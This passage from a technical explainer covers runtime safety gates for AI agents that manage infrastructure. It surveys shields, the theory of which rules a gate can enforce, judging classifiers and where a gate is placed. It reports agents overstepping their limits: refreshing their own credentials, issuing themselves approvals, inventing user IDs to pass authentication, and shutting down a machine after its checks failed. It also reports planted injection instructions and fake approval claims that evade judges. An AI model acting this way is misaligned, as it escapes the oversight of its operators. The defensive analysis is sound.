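*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) presents a shield for language-model agents working in environments where the probabilities of outcomes are unknown. Engineers first choose a few yes-or-no facts to describe the state, such as whether the agent can write files and whether it has received confirmation. They also list the possible outcomes of each type of tool call. The shield learns the rest from logs of earlier runs. A HALT action, which ends the task and hands control to a person, is always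 available.

The logs show how often each action led to each outcome. To allow for chance, the method considers a whole set C(s, a) of probabilities that are reasonably close to those frequencies. It then calculates the highest probability of harm within *k* steps, assuming both the worst probabilities in the set and an agent that always picks the most dangerous permitted action:

V₀(s) = 1 if s is unsafe, otherwise 0

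Vₖ(s) = the largest value of Σ q(s′) · Vₖ₋₁(s′), over all permitted actions a and all q in C(s, a)

Unsafe states keep the value 1, and HALT leads to a safe state with the value 0. If the resulting value for the starting state is too high, the program forbids actions one at a time, preferably ones the task rarely needs, until the value is low enough.

This bound covers the whole task, so it avoids the problem with repeated risks. If the shop's agent started with one healthy replica, a shield certified at 2% over 20 turns could not let it simply wait. The bound also holds for any agent behind the shield, so a company can replace the language model without recomputing the bound, as long as the tools and environment stay the same.

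Baheri and Wei tested the method in a simulated file system, using logs from 4,000 runs of a scripted agent that never did anything dangerous. A simpler shield treated anything absent from the logs as impossible, so it certified a risk of zero, but an adversarial agent then caused harm every time. Baheri and Wei's shield treated actions absent from the logs as maximally uncertain. It blocked the dangerous ones and forbade only 4.2% of all combinations of state and action.

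They then put language models behind the same shield. An attacker's instruction, hidden in a file, told the agent in some runs to delete production logs and send them out. When the shield blocked a call, the model could try again, but the fourth refusal in a row ended the task. These are the results for three versions of Qwen2.5, with 150 runs in each condition:

| Model | Unsafe runs, no shield | Unsafe runs, shield | Success, no shield | Success, shield |
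|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3B | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| 7B | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

The seven agents tested produced no unsafe outcomes in 1,050 shielded runs. Without the shield, the 3B model had been changing permissions before getting confirmation. It did better with the shield because, after a refusal, it went back and got the confirmation. The 1.5B model repeated the same forbidden call until the shield halted it. These models are small by current standards. A stronger one might complete more tasks, but the same bound would apply to it.

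### A shield built from a manual

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) starts from a written manual like those companies give their staff. Claude Opus 5 translates the manual into temporal formulas, which constrain the order of tool calls, and separate conditions on the calls' arguments. A program turns the formulas into a game and marks which calls are unsafe in each state, including those that would make a later violation unavoidable. It also marks the calls that bring the task closer to completion. During the run, an SMT solver helps check the arguments.

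MENTOR can intervene in two ways. One version blocks an unsafe call and sends the agent the relevant sentence from the manual, along with a call that would be allowed. The other version works more like a pre-shield and needs access to the model's token probabilities. While the model is writing a call, it sets the probability to zero for any token that could lead only to unsafe tool names, and for tokens that would complete certain unsafe arguments.

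The suggestions seem to matter a lot. In one test, a customer asked for a business-class flight that the manual didn't permit. AgentSpec blocked the call in 13 of 20 runs without suggesting an alternative, and in five of those the agent never booked any flight. MENTOR blocked the same call and proposed an economy ticket.

Anand and colleagues counted a task as reliable if the agent completed it correctly in all five attempts. On 47 operations tasks, where an agent might have to run a vulnerability scan before installing software, GPT-5.4 mini's score rose from 62% to 77% with MENTOR, and Claude Haiku 4.5's rose from 64% to 72%. The standard errors are six or seven points, so the second gain could be due to chance. However, both models improved in all four domains of this benchmark, by 3 to 27 points. On a set of banking tasks from another benchmark, the score of a small open model, Llama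 3.1 8B, rose from 0% to 76%.

The game does not prevent every failure. One language model translated the manual, and another interprets the user's request and any tool results written in plain text. If either makes a mistake, the game may enforce the wrong rule or start from the wrong state. The game also looks ahead only at the order of tool calls. The solver checks arguments one call at a time, so MENTOR could presumably miss a value that is acceptable now but makes a required call impossible later. MENTOR normally stops the agent from finishing while a duty is outstanding, but in the operations tests it no longer did so after 25 tool calls.

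### A shield in name only

Some tools are called shields even though they don't solve a game. In their study of agents that plan medical evacuations, Kekatos and colleagues use the term for a gate that applies each proposed call to a copy of the system's state and carries out the call only if the rules hold there. With two healthy replicas, this gate would simulate the draining, find one replica still running, and allow it.

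An engineer can foresee some actions that would lead to trouble and write rules against them. One of the study's rules forbids opening a data channel that would let an unapproved computer reach a patient's record, even before the record moves. Synthesis would derive such restrictions from the model, so the engineer wouldn't have to think of each one.

In the study's small test with a real language model, Llama 3.2 3B ran 12 episodes in each of four conditions. When an attacker planted an instruction, the agent reached a forbidden state in six episodes without the gate and in none with it. With so few episodes, the true rate with the gate could be as high as 24%. The gate refused an average of 4.6 calls per episode without an attack and 2.4 with one, so most of the inconvenience fell on harmless work.

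In a larger test of 400 episodes with a scripted planner, violations fell from 77% to zero, while successful deliveries of the patient's record fell from 100% to 85%. In the failed deliveries, no approved facility was reachable, so a correct gate had to block them. Kekatos and colleagues also found that three tools could initially place records without passing the check, and that the agent could issue itself the approvals it needed. They fixed both problems, which would have made a synthesized shield just as vulnerable.

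### What stands in the way for real infrastructure

The shop's game has four states because it covers one service. Twenty such services would give 4²⁰ states, or about a trillion. Koenighofer and colleagues say that current methods can handle billions of states and that real applications may need far more. It helps to leave out everything irrelevant to the rule or to split the system into parts, but the parts may not be independent.

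Suppose the shop adds a second service, also with three replicas, and the agent can still restore only one replica per turn. If each service has one healthy replica left, separate shields would each treat their own service's state as safe and require a restoration. The agent can carry out only one restoration, so a failure in the other service would then break R3 there. A single shield for both services would exclude this state and act earlier to avoid it.

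Somebody also has to write the model, which Pranger and Könighofer describe as the main remaining obstacle now that their software automates most of the other steps. Their tool generates models for a collection of simple grid worlds, but there is no equivalent for a company's cloud account.

Failures are likely to be the hardest part to model. The solution for R3 assumes that at most one replica breaks per turn, but a power cut or a bad configuration file can break several at once. If two can fail in the same turn, the first round of the algorithm removes state 1 and the second removes states 2 and 3, which leaves no states and therefore no shield. The engineers would then have to find a faster way to restore replicas, or accept a weaker rule or some risk.

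Logs can supply probabilities, but certifying a small risk takes a lot of data. In Baheri and Wei's method, the total difference allowed between the observed and the true probabilities is

β = √((2/n) · ln((2ᵏ − 2) · R/δ))

where *n* is the number of observations, *k* the number of possible outcomes, *R* the number of combinations of state and action, and δ the accepted chance that the bound fails. Take two possible outcomes, 100 combinations and δ = 0.05. After 1,000 observations of an action, its true failure rate could still be 6.4 percentage points above the observed rate. To narrow this to half a point would take about 166,000 observations. The method can do without such numbers if an action has no harmful outcome on the engineers' list, but if they leave out an outcome that can really happen, the guarantee fails.

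A shield also needs accurate information about the system's state. A replica may pass its health check while returning errors to every customer. If one of three replicas reported as healthy may be broken, the shield has to assume that only two work, and would never let the agent drain one, even for routine maintenance. Computing the best strategy under partial observation is hard in general and sometimes impossible, although Koenighofer and colleagues note that a cautious approximation can still be sound.

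The yes-or-no facts in Baheri and Wei's method can also leave out something important. Baheri and Wei test for this by checking whether earlier states help predict what happens next. When they removed the fact recording confirmation, the test detected a problem in four of the seven cases it could examine. Passing the test does not prove that the set of facts is complete.

Allowing for all these unknowns can leave the agent with very few permitted actions. Baheri and Wei note that a shield that permits only HALT always meets its safety target but is "safe and useless". In a grid world where they could calculate the exact risk, one of their shields certified a risk of at most 7.2% when the true figure was 0.9%, and it blocked half of the available moves. Engineers therefore need to measure how many tasks an agent can still complete behind a shield, as well as how many violations the shield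 prevents.

HALT isn't always safe either. It is a good response to a doubtful request to delete a database, because the data will still be there when an engineer wakes up. But when only one healthy replica is left at three in the morning, halting is as risky as waiting, so the shop needs a shield that can start the restoration itself.

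## Which rules can be enforced, and which cannot?

Even with a perfect model of the shop's systems, no gate could enforce R4, which requires someone to eventually revoke every temporary permission. The rules a gate can enforce depend on whether it can only stop a program, can delay actions, or can take actions itself.

### Monitors that can only stop a program

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), considered monitors that watch each step a program is about to take and halt the program if the step would break a rule. Such a monitor works under three constraints, and only safety properties can be enforced under all of them. First, the monitor observes a single trace, so each trace must obey or break the rule on its own. Second, it can't observe later steps, so it has to halt the program as soon as the trace so far breaks the rule. Later steps might have put things right, but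 the program could stop before taking them. Third, it has to reject every bad trace after a finite number of steps.

A rule about access, such as "staging servers never read the backups", is a safety property, but a rule about what people can learn usually isn't. For example, to check that nobody on the staging network can infer anything about customers' orders, the shop would have to know how staging would have looked if the orders had been different, and a single trace doesn't show that. A monitor can only enforce a stricter rule, such as a ban on copying production data to staging.

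Schneider also discusses a customer who has paid for a service. A monitor can forbid the seller to do anything except deliver, but the seller can still stop without delivering. The shop would have the same problem if its gate refused every other action until the agent gave up its temporary permission, because the agent could crash and the permission would remain.

### Holding actions back

A monitor can enforce more rules if it can delay actions. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies *edit automata*, which can suppress a program's actions and insert others. An edit automaton can hold back a series of actions while the program continues as if they had happened, then release them all once the series obeys the rule.

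This works for *renewal properties*. A rule is a renewal property if an infinite run obeys it exactly when infinitely many of the run's finite prefixes obey it. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties.

For R4, a run is in order whenever no temporary permission is outstanding. If the agent can hold only one permission at a time, R4 is a renewal property, because the run is in order again after each revocation. But suppose permissions overlap:

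grant 1, grant 2, revoke 1, grant 3, revoke 2, grant 4, revoke 3, …

The agent eventually revokes each permission, so this run obeys R4. But after the first grant, at least one permission is always outstanding, so an edit automaton that held the actions until none was outstanding would never release them. Ligatti and colleagues show that edit automata can't enforce a rule of this form when there are two or more resources.

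Even with one permission, the method would be useless to the shop, because the agent needs the permission before it can do the work. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor can't simulate an action that depends on an outside system. If it only simulates sending an email, for example, no reply will come. Most infrastructure changes also depend on outside systems. A Terraform plan is an exception, since a checker can examine the whole list of changes before any take effect.

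### Events that a gate can't block

Some safety properties are unenforceable too. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. Each violation happens at a definite moment, but a monitor can't prevent it because "the passage of time cannot be stopped".

Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), made this precise by separating events that a monitor can block from events that it can only observe, such as clock ticks. They compare two rules:

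- After a failed login, nobody may log in for three time units.
- The system must answer every request within three time units.

Both rules are safety properties, but a monitor that can only block actions can enforce only the rule about logins, by refusing any login that would break it. A clock tick breaks the rule about requests, and the monitor cannot block a clock tick. Just before the tick, the system could still have answered in time, so there was no reason to intervene earlier.

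In general, if P is a rule that such a monitor can enforce, then

for every run σ outside P, there is an *i* such that σᵢ does not end in an unblockable event and no continuation of σᵢ is in P.

A monitor can enforce a rule only if each violation becomes certain at an event that the monitor could have blocked. R3 also fails this condition, because a crash can take down the last healthy replica and no gate can block a crash. The shield for R3 compensates by restoring replicas early, which works only if crashes are no more frequent than its model allows. The gate may also be unable to block an engineer's manual edits to the firewall.

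### Ray's theorem for agents

Ray's *What Can Be Enforced?* (July 2026) applies this theory to agents whose actions are irreversible. Ray proves that a gate can be both sound and transparent for exactly those safety properties where it can decide, from the actions so far and the proposed action, whether the resulting history is still permitted. A Cedar policy alone can't decide this for R2 because it has no memory, but a monitor that stores the times of backup checks can.

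One half of the proof is simple. If the gate can recognize permitted histories, it can allow an action exactly when the resulting history is also permitted. This gate is sound because the history never becomes forbidden. It is also transparent because a run that obeys a safety property never passes through a forbidden history.

The other half shows why no gate can be both sound and transparent for R4. Suppose one were, and the agent grants itself a permission, then reads logs forever without revoking it. After ten actions, the agent could still obey R4 by revoking the permission on the eleventh, so a transparent gate must allow the first ten. The same argument applies after any number of actions. The gate therefore allows the whole run, which violates R4, so it isn't sound.

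Letting the gate choose randomly or replace one action with another doesn't help. A replacement that does something different breaks transparency, and one with the same effect leaves the original problem unsolved. A gate that refused all temporary permissions would be sound, but it would block every repair that needs one.

Ray's theorem assumes that the gate receives perfect facts, such as whether a backup passed its check, which R2 depends on. In practice, developers have to connect the rule's events to what the software does. *Instrumenting Runtime Enforcement* (2025), by Hublet, Basin and colleagues, describes this as a separate task of ensuring that "system actions report the right events". Schneider gives the example of a rule against sending messages after reading a file, which works only if its definition of "send" covers every way to send a message, including any obscure ones.

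The theorem also treats a blocked action as if nothing had happened. That is reasonable for an unwanted payment, but less so when the website has one healthy replica left and the gate blocks the agent's attempt to restore another.

### Can a program tell whether a rule ever forbids anything?

Before using a rule, engineers may also want to check whether it forbids anything at all, since a mistake could keep it from ever applying. Ray proves that for some rule languages, no program can check this for every rule.

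The proof uses a Minsky machine, a simple computer with two counters that it can increase, decrease and test for zero. Given enough time, such a machine can carry out any computation, and no algorithm can decide in every case whether it will halt. For any such machine, Ray constructs a rule that follows the machine's program by one step per action and forbids the action at which the machine halts. No algorithm can therefore decide in advance, for every such rule, whether it will ever forbid an action. A gate can still enforce the rule, because it only has to run the program one step at a time.

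A rule language for infrastructure could become this powerful if its rules could count running servers and databases without an upper limit and test whether either count is zero. Limiting the counts removes the difficulty. If a rule allows at most ten servers at once, for example, there are only 11 permitted values to examine, zero through ten.

The analysis is also possible if counters can only increase and the rules compare each counter only with fixed numbers, never with another counter. Suppose the agent may create at most *C* databases a day. Once the count *n* exceeds *C*, its exact value no longer matters, so the analysis can replace it with

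min(n, C + 1)

A limit of five databases then leaves seven values to consider, from 0 to 6. A second limit of 20 servers leaves 22 values, so together they have 7 × 22 = 154 combinations. If the limit applies to each customer separately, the analysis only needs to examine one customer, because one customer's count doesn't affect another's. The rule can start a new counter each day, so it never needs to decrease one, but a trusted clock has to supply the date.

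Ray shows that this class also includes rules that require authentication before access and rules that forbid further messages after a user revokes access. The analysis is in PSPACE, so the memory it needs grows only polynomially with the size of the rules, although the running time may grow exponentially.

### How the shop can enforce R4

With ◇ for "at some point from now on", R4 says:

□ ∀p. grant(p) → ◇ revoke(p)

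The shop can turn this into a safety property by adding a deadline of one hour:

□ ∀p. grant(p) → ◇[0,1] revoke(p)

A gate that only blocks still can't enforce it, because the clock breaks the rule. One solution is to regulate the use of the permission instead:

□ ∀p. use(p) → (¬revoke(p) S[0,1] grant(p))

This rule allows the agent to use a permission only if someone granted it within the last hour and nobody has revoked it since. Like the ban on logins, it is enforceable because the gate can refuse each use. The usual implementation is a credential with an expiry time, which the cloud provider checks on every request.

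The other solution is an enforcer that can act. In *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement* (2024), Hublet, Lima and colleagues divide events into those the enforcer can cause, suppress or only observe. Their main example is a privacy rule requiring a company to delete a user's data within 30 days of a request. The enforcer can't stop time, but it can delete the data itself just before the deadline. Their later tool EnfGuard, described in *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* (2025), keeps a queue of duties with deadlines and removes those the system has already fulfilled.

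Suppose the agent grants itself a permission at 03:10 and then crashes:

| Time | Event | Gate that only blocks | Expiring credential | Enforcer that acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 03:10 | Agent receives permission | Allows it | Sets expiry for 04:10 | Adds "revoke by 04:10" to its queue |
| 03:25 | Agent crashes | No action to block | Still valid | Duty still in queue |
| 04:10 | Deadline | Permission still works | Permission stops working | Has just revoked the permission |

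An enforcer has to be fast enough. In the model of Hublet and colleagues, the time between clock ticks must satisfy

t > δ(system) + 2 · δ(communication) + δ(enforcer)

where each δ is a worst-case delay. If the provider needs up to two seconds to report an event and carry out a command, each message takes up to 0.1 seconds, and the enforcer needs 0.3, then ticks must be more than 2.5 seconds apart. That is no obstacle to a one-hour deadline. EnfGuard can also process 1,000 to 10,000 events per second, far more than a single agent is likely to produce.

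R4 has no deadline, but without one the enforcer never has to act. Adding a deadline makes the rule stricter, so enforcing the new rule also enforces R4. However, the agent may then lose its permission in the middle of a long repair. If the agent can renew its permission, the engineers should limit the number of renewals, or it could keep the permission indefinitely.

An enforcer can't revoke a permission if the provider's API is down, while a credential with an expiry time expires without any further call. But expiry doesn't undo what the agent did with the permission, such as creating a permanent account for itself. The shop could use both methods and add a rule against granting permanent permissions.

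### Rules that depend on judgement

Some rules depend on facts that no program can determine exactly, such as whether a change matches what the user asked for. Anthropic's log of cases in which its agents did more than users intended includes one where an agent attempted migrations against a production database. The same command could have been fine if the user had wanted it.

A judging model typically gives each proposed action a risk score, and the gate blocks the action if the score reaches a threshold θ. The gate then has two error rates:

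β = P(score < θ | the action breaks the rule), the rate of missed violations

α = P(score ≥ θ | the action obeys the rule), the rate of false blocks

Raising the threshold reduces false blocks but lets more violations through. Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics to show that, for any given rate of missed violations, the information available to the judge determines the lowest possible rate of false blocks. A better judge can get closer to this minimum, but lowering it requires more information.

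Anthropic's two-stage classifier for Claude Code shows the trade-off between false blocks and misses. The fast first stage alone had 8.5% false blocks and 6.6% misses, according to gu-log (2026), a blog that summarized Anthropic's tests. With both stages, the classifier has 0.4% false blocks and 17% misses. The second stage can clear actions that the first wrongly flagged, but it can't catch anything the first let through, so it can only add misses.

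The error rates may be much worse for infrastructure. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a stress test with 128 scenarios, involving tasks like restarting services or cleaning up branches. Claude Code's automatic mode missed 81.0% of the 142 actions that went too far and blocked 19.8% of the 111 acceptable ones. Some of the missed actions never reached the classifier, but even among the actions that went too far and did reach it, the classifier missed 70.3%. The exact figures should be treated with some caution because this is a secondhand account of a test with an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and another model helped label the actions.

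Small miss rates also add up. If the judge misses each violation independently with probability β, the chance that at least one of *H* attempted violations gets through is

1 − (1 − β)ᴴ

With a 5% miss rate and 20 attempts, this is 64%.

Engineers can choose the threshold from examples of known violations, and Ray gives a method that guarantees a limit on the average risk. To keep the miss rate at or below τ with *n* known violations, the method sorts their scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at the score in position (*n* + 1)τ, rounded down. If that position is zero, the gate must block everything, so a 5% limit needs at least 19 known violations. Applying the 5% limit to a whole run of 20 actions sets τ to 0.05/20, which needs at least 399. Ray tested 23 judging models on a benchmark with 35 violations and used half of them to set the threshold. That was too few for a 5%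 limit, so the gate blocked everything for every model.

The guarantee depends on future violations resembling the known ones, and an attacker can craft violations that don't. When Ray added a short claim that an administrator had already approved the action, the miss rate at a fixed threshold rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of 11 models.

More context can help. In another test, Ray gave models pairs of tool calls that were identical except that the instruction for one came from the user and the instruction for the other came from a tool's output. A model with 7 billion parameters identified the unauthorized call in 116 of 123 pairs. One with 3 billion gave both calls the same score in 108 pairs, although it had the same information.

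*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) uses panels of different models as judges that vote on infrastructure changes. In one example, an agent deletes a folder called "active" to free disk space because it misunderstands the name and doesn't realize that the folder holds the database's only current restore points. On test scenarios with a clear answer, a single judge approved 18.5% of unsafe changes, while the panel approved 0.3%. The panel took a median of about 1.5 to 4 seconds, depending on the level of risk.

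Adding judges greatly reduces missed violations only if the judges make different mistakes. If any judge can block a change, three judges that each miss 10% of violations independently will together miss only 0.1%, but they will still miss 10% if they share the same blind spots. For this reason, He and Yu require a mix of model families and treat the errors of similar models as highly correlated unless evidence shows otherwise. False blocks can also add up, so three judges that each wrongly block 10% of acceptable changes may together block up to 30%.

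The shop can make some judgements before a repair begins. If engineers label the databases that hold personal data, the gate only has to read the label. Engineers can still label a database wrongly, but they have time to check, and an attacker who plants text in a log can't use it to change the gate's decision.

### Blocking changes what the agent does next

An agent may respond to a refusal by asking for help or by looking for another way to do the same thing. Ray shows that two agents that behave identically without a gate can need very different amounts of blocking, because one stops after a refusal and the other attempts a new violation. Engineers therefore can't use recordings of an agent running without a gate to predict how well a gate will work.

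Ray also ran an agent with and without gates on tasks in which attackers had planted instructions, with 949 runs in each condition:

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |

The smaller judge stopped most attacks, but it did so by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. The larger judge's effect on attacks could have been due to chance. In a separate comparison on 389 tasks, 29 attacks succeeded only without the larger judge's gate and 22 succeeded only with it. Some of those 22 may reflect ordinary variation between runs, but others probably happened because a refusal led the agent to take different actions.

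In *The Verifier Tax* (2026), Dantas and colleagues measured this effect on τ-bench. The gate blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely. Some agents invented user IDs to get past authentication, and others found different unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues caution that this finding comes from a single study. Agent-C improved task success on the same benchmark, perhaps because it makes the model generate a permitted call instead of only refusing the bad one.

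### Infrastructure rules by class

The table shows which kinds of infrastructure rules a machine can check. Every entry assumes that the agent cannot bypass the gate.

| Class | Example | Checkable? | Method | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Staging servers can't read backups | Yes | Solver for the policy, gate for each request | The provider applies policies as the solver models them |
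| Reachability | R1: no database accepts connections from the internet | Yes, before the change | Network model with a solver or a tool like Batfish | The model matches the real devices, and the record of them is complete |
| Ordering | R2: no deletion without a recent backup check | Yes, at each action | Runtime monitor | The monitor receives every relevant event, correctly reported |
| Quotas | At most five new databases a day | Yes, and engineers can analyze the rule in advance | Counters that only increase | The clock is right and the count is complete |
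| Cleanup | R4: temporary permissions end | Only with a deadline | Expiring credentials or an enforcer that acts | The provider checks expiry times, or revocation succeeds in time |
| Capacity under failure | R3: one replica is always healthy | Yes, for a stated number of failures | Shield | The failure model and the health checks are accurate |
| Performance | Checkout responds within two seconds | Only as an estimate in advance; a monitor can detect violations | Load simulation and monitoring | The simulated load resembles real traffic |
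| Data correctness | Moved orders match the originals | Partly | Database constraints and comparison of the two copies | Engineers have defined what counts as correct, and the originals are right |
| Intent | The change is what the user wanted | No, only with some rate of error | Judging models or human review | Test cases resemble real ones, and attackers can't sway the judge |

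## Where must the check sit so that every action passes through it?

A gate can stop only the actions that reach it. Suppose the shop's engineers give the agent a tool for deleting databases and put a gate in front of that tool to enforce R2. If the agent can also run shell commands and finds a token for the cloud provider's API, as the PocketOS agent did, it can delete a database without using the tool. The proof that the gate enforces R2 would still be correct, but the gate would never receive the request.

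In computer science, *complete mediation* means that every action must pass through the check. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) applies the idea to agents and traces it to a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder.

How much a gate has to check depends on the rule. Write A for the actions that the agent can carry out, B for the actions that could break the rule, and G for the actions that the gate checks. Mediation is complete for that rule if

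A ∩ B ⊆ G

In words, the gate checks every action the agent can carry out that could break the rule. For R2, B includes every way of deleting a production database but excludes reading a log. Engineers can enlarge G by moving the check to a point that more actions pass through, or shrink A, for example by keeping the token out of the agent's reach.

### Five positions for a gate

The program that runs the model in a loop can check each tool call before carrying it out. This program has the most context because it holds the whole conversation, but it often runs on the same machine as the code the agent writes. Microsoft first put the checks there for Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs cloud systems. When the agent's access token expired during an early test, the agent obtained a new one itself, although a separate part of the program was supposed to issue credentials. Microsoft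 concluded that better checks in the same place would not have helped, because the agent could interfere with them. It now runs the agent's code in a separate virtual machine.

A tool gateway is a separate program between the agent and its tools. The agent can't alter it, but it checks only the calls that go through it.

The cloud provider's permission system checks every request to the provider's API, whether it comes from a tool, a script or a person. This is the best place to enforce most infrastructure rules, because servers, databases and permissions normally change only through that API. But the permission system has no record of what the user asked the agent to do, and it doesn't check what the agent does inside a database it has already logged in to. If the agent emptied the orders table, for example, the provider's API would receive no request.

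If the shop runs its website on Kubernetes, changes to the website go through the Kubernetes API server. The server first checks whether the account may make this kind of change, and then *admission control* examines the content of the change. For example, an agent may have permission to change the number of replicas, but admission control can still stop it from setting the number to zero. Podala Narasimha gives a sample admission policy that does this and also stops agents from deleting services or changing the parts of the cluster that run Kubernetes and the agents themselves. The API server enforces the policy even if the agent skips the gateway.

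A rule in this position must apply to the account that makes the changes. In Podala Narasimha's full design, the agents have no connection to the API server, and separate tool programs make the changes under their own accounts. The printed sample applies only to the agents' accounts. The full design, as described, extends the admission policies to the tool programs' accounts, but an engineer who copied only the sample would leave those accounts uncovered.

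The operating system handles every file access, program start and network connection on the agent's machine, so a monitor there misses very little. But its records lack detail. For example, it might log a connection to the provider's API without showing whether the request lists the databases or deletes one.

| Position of the gate | What it can inspect | Database deletions it can check |
|---|---|---|
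| Agent's own program | Tool, arguments and conversation | Those that the agent requests as tool calls |
| Tool gateway | Tool, arguments and caller's identity | Those sent through the gateway |
| Provider's permission system | API request and the identity behind it | All that use the provider's API |
| Kubernetes admission control | Content of a change to the cluster | Only those of databases managed by the cluster |
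| Operating system | Files, programs and network connections | None reliably, because it can't tell a deletion from other requests |

### Measuring what a gate misses

In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) list 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect and eight arrangements of checks, from none to a check in the operating system's kernel. They first worked out which paths each arrangement should cover. A simple gateway covers one, the agent's own permission checks cover five, and a check in the kernel could cover at least 13. Five paths escape every arrangement outside the kernel, so adding a gateway to the agent's own checks doesn't cover them.

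Toyoda and colleagues then tested the arrangements with a fixed script of 15 actions instead of a live model, so that every run was the same. A sensor in the kernel recorded what happened. Seven actions were tool calls, and the other eight included writing files and opening network connections directly. A gateway combined with the agent's own checks evaluated all seven tool calls and none of the other actions. ActPlane, a control in the kernel, evaluated seven of the other eight actions and no tool calls. Together, the two would have covered 14 of the 15.

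ActPlane missed the tool calls because it monitors only certain kernel operations. A check in the same position could have covered them, so a check's position determines only the most it can cover.

The script used only four of the 15 paths, so the results for the other 11 are predictions. An action counts as "checked" if a control evaluated it, even if the control's decision was wrong.

None of the eight arrangements places a check in the cloud provider's permission system. An action that bypasses every check on the agent's side still has to go through the provider's API to delete a database, so R2 is easier to cover than these results suggest. A rule against sending customer records to an outside website is much easier to bypass, because the provider's API may never be involved.

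In one arrangement, a firewall around the agent blocked both of the script's direct network connections without checking them against any rule. Blocking a whole path is often simpler than inspecting everything that uses it.

### Amazon's AgentCore gateway

In *Agent Safety is a Box*, Brooker explains that AgentCore, Amazon's service for running agents, runs the agent in an isolated environment that can send data only to a gateway. Without that restriction, the gateway would check only the calls that the agent sent through it. A company that uses the gateway but runs its agent elsewhere therefore has to block the agent's other network routes itself.

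AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes the checks. Once engineers attach a set of rules written in Cedar, Amazon's authorization language, the gateway refuses every tool call that no rule permits. The shop might begin with this rule:

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"DeleteDatabase",
  resource
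)
when {
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  principal.getTag("role") == "repair-agent" &&
  ["staging-1", "staging-2"].contains(context.input.database)
};
```

This lets the repair agent delete two staging databases. The engineers don't need a rule against deleting production databases, because nothing permits it.

Before the rule takes effect, AgentCore checks that it refers only to tools and arguments that exist. It then analyzes the whole rule set for mistakes, such as a permission that another rule cancels. In AWS's example, one rule allows refunds under $100 to gold customers, and another forbids refunds under $500 to the same customers.

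When the agent requests the list of available tools, the gateway evaluates the rules with the caller's identity filled in and the arguments left open. It leaves out any tool that the rules would refuse whatever the arguments. The shop's agent would still see `DeleteDatabase`, since the rule allows some deletions, but would not see a tool for switching off the audit log if no rule permitted it.

A model could try to call a hidden tool by guessing its name or finding it in a document, although AWS says that a model can't try to use a tool it doesn't know exists. The gateway would still refuse the call, so the guarantee doesn't depend on hiding the tool. Hiding it mainly keeps the agent from wasting attempts.

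When the agent makes a call, the gateway evaluates the rules again with the actual arguments. Engineers can test a new rule in a log-only mode, which records how often the rule would have changed a decision. They can also set all the rules to log-only at once, and then no rule can deny anything, according to AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode*. A company could therefore have correct rules and send every action through the gateway, but still block nothing because of one setting.

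### Which inputs can a rule trust?

One of the two inputs to the shop's Cedar rule is the caller's role, which comes from a token signed by the company's identity provider. AWS verifies the signature, so the model can't change the role without making the token invalid. But a genuine token, like the one in the PocketOS case, shows only who is calling, not whether the call is a good idea.

The model supplies the database name as an argument, but the rule can still rely on it because the argument determines what the tool does. If the model writes `staging-1`, the tool deletes `staging-1`, even if the model chose the wrong database. Brooker's example rule, which limits refunds to less than $500, works for the same reason, provided the tool pays exactly the amount in the argument.

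An argument that describes the world is much less reliable. The Cedar version of R2 needs the number of hours since someone verified a backup. If the shop made this number an argument of the deletion tool, the model would supply it, and it might write 1 because it misread a log or followed instructions in an attacker's text. The number therefore has to come from a program outside the agent.

That program needs a trustworthy record. For R2, the backup tool should report its own results, because the agent's statement that a check succeeded is just more model output. The record also has to cover every way the relevant facts can change. If an engineer deletes a backup by hand, the tool gateway's log won't show it. The provider's audit log should show the deletion, but it may not show whether anyone tested the backup.

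Microsoft describes a case where the necessary evidence was missing. Azure SRE Agent had to complete five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. After the third check, the logging service became unavailable. The agent remembered a similar case in which shutting down had been safe, so it went ahead. Write passedᵢ(v) for a record that machine *v* has passed check *i*. A monitor could have enforced this rule:

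□ ∀v. stop(v) → (◆passed₁(v) ∧ … ∧ ◆passed₅(v))

Two of the five records would have been missing, so the monitor would have blocked the shutdown. The rule would also need a time limit, like R2's. But a better rule alone would not have been enough, because the shutdown took a path that Microsoft's approval policy didn't intercept.

### Giving the agent fewer actions

The most direct way to achieve complete mediation is to give the model nothing except a way to propose actions. Habibi and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *ARBITER*, do this for Kubernetes repairs. The model receives a structured description of a fault and returns one action in a fixed format. It never holds permission to change the cluster. It can propose four actions:

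- add one replica
- increase a service's processor allowance by up to a tenth of a core
- remove one replica from its current server so that Kubernetes can start it elsewhere
- return a service to its previous software version

A deterministic program checks the format, target and size of the action. Just before carrying it out, the program also checks the current state of the cluster, including whether removing a replica would leave too few running. If the minimum number of replicas is set suitably, this would prevent the agent from breaking R3 directly, although a later crash could still break it.

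Habibi and Leon-Garcia ran 78 recorded model outputs through the checker. It allowed 77 and denied one, which would have added three replicas when the limit was one. It also rejected all 11 inputs they had designed to be invalid or excessive. The 77 approvals show that the models could use the format and mostly stayed within the limits, but they don't show that the repairs were right.

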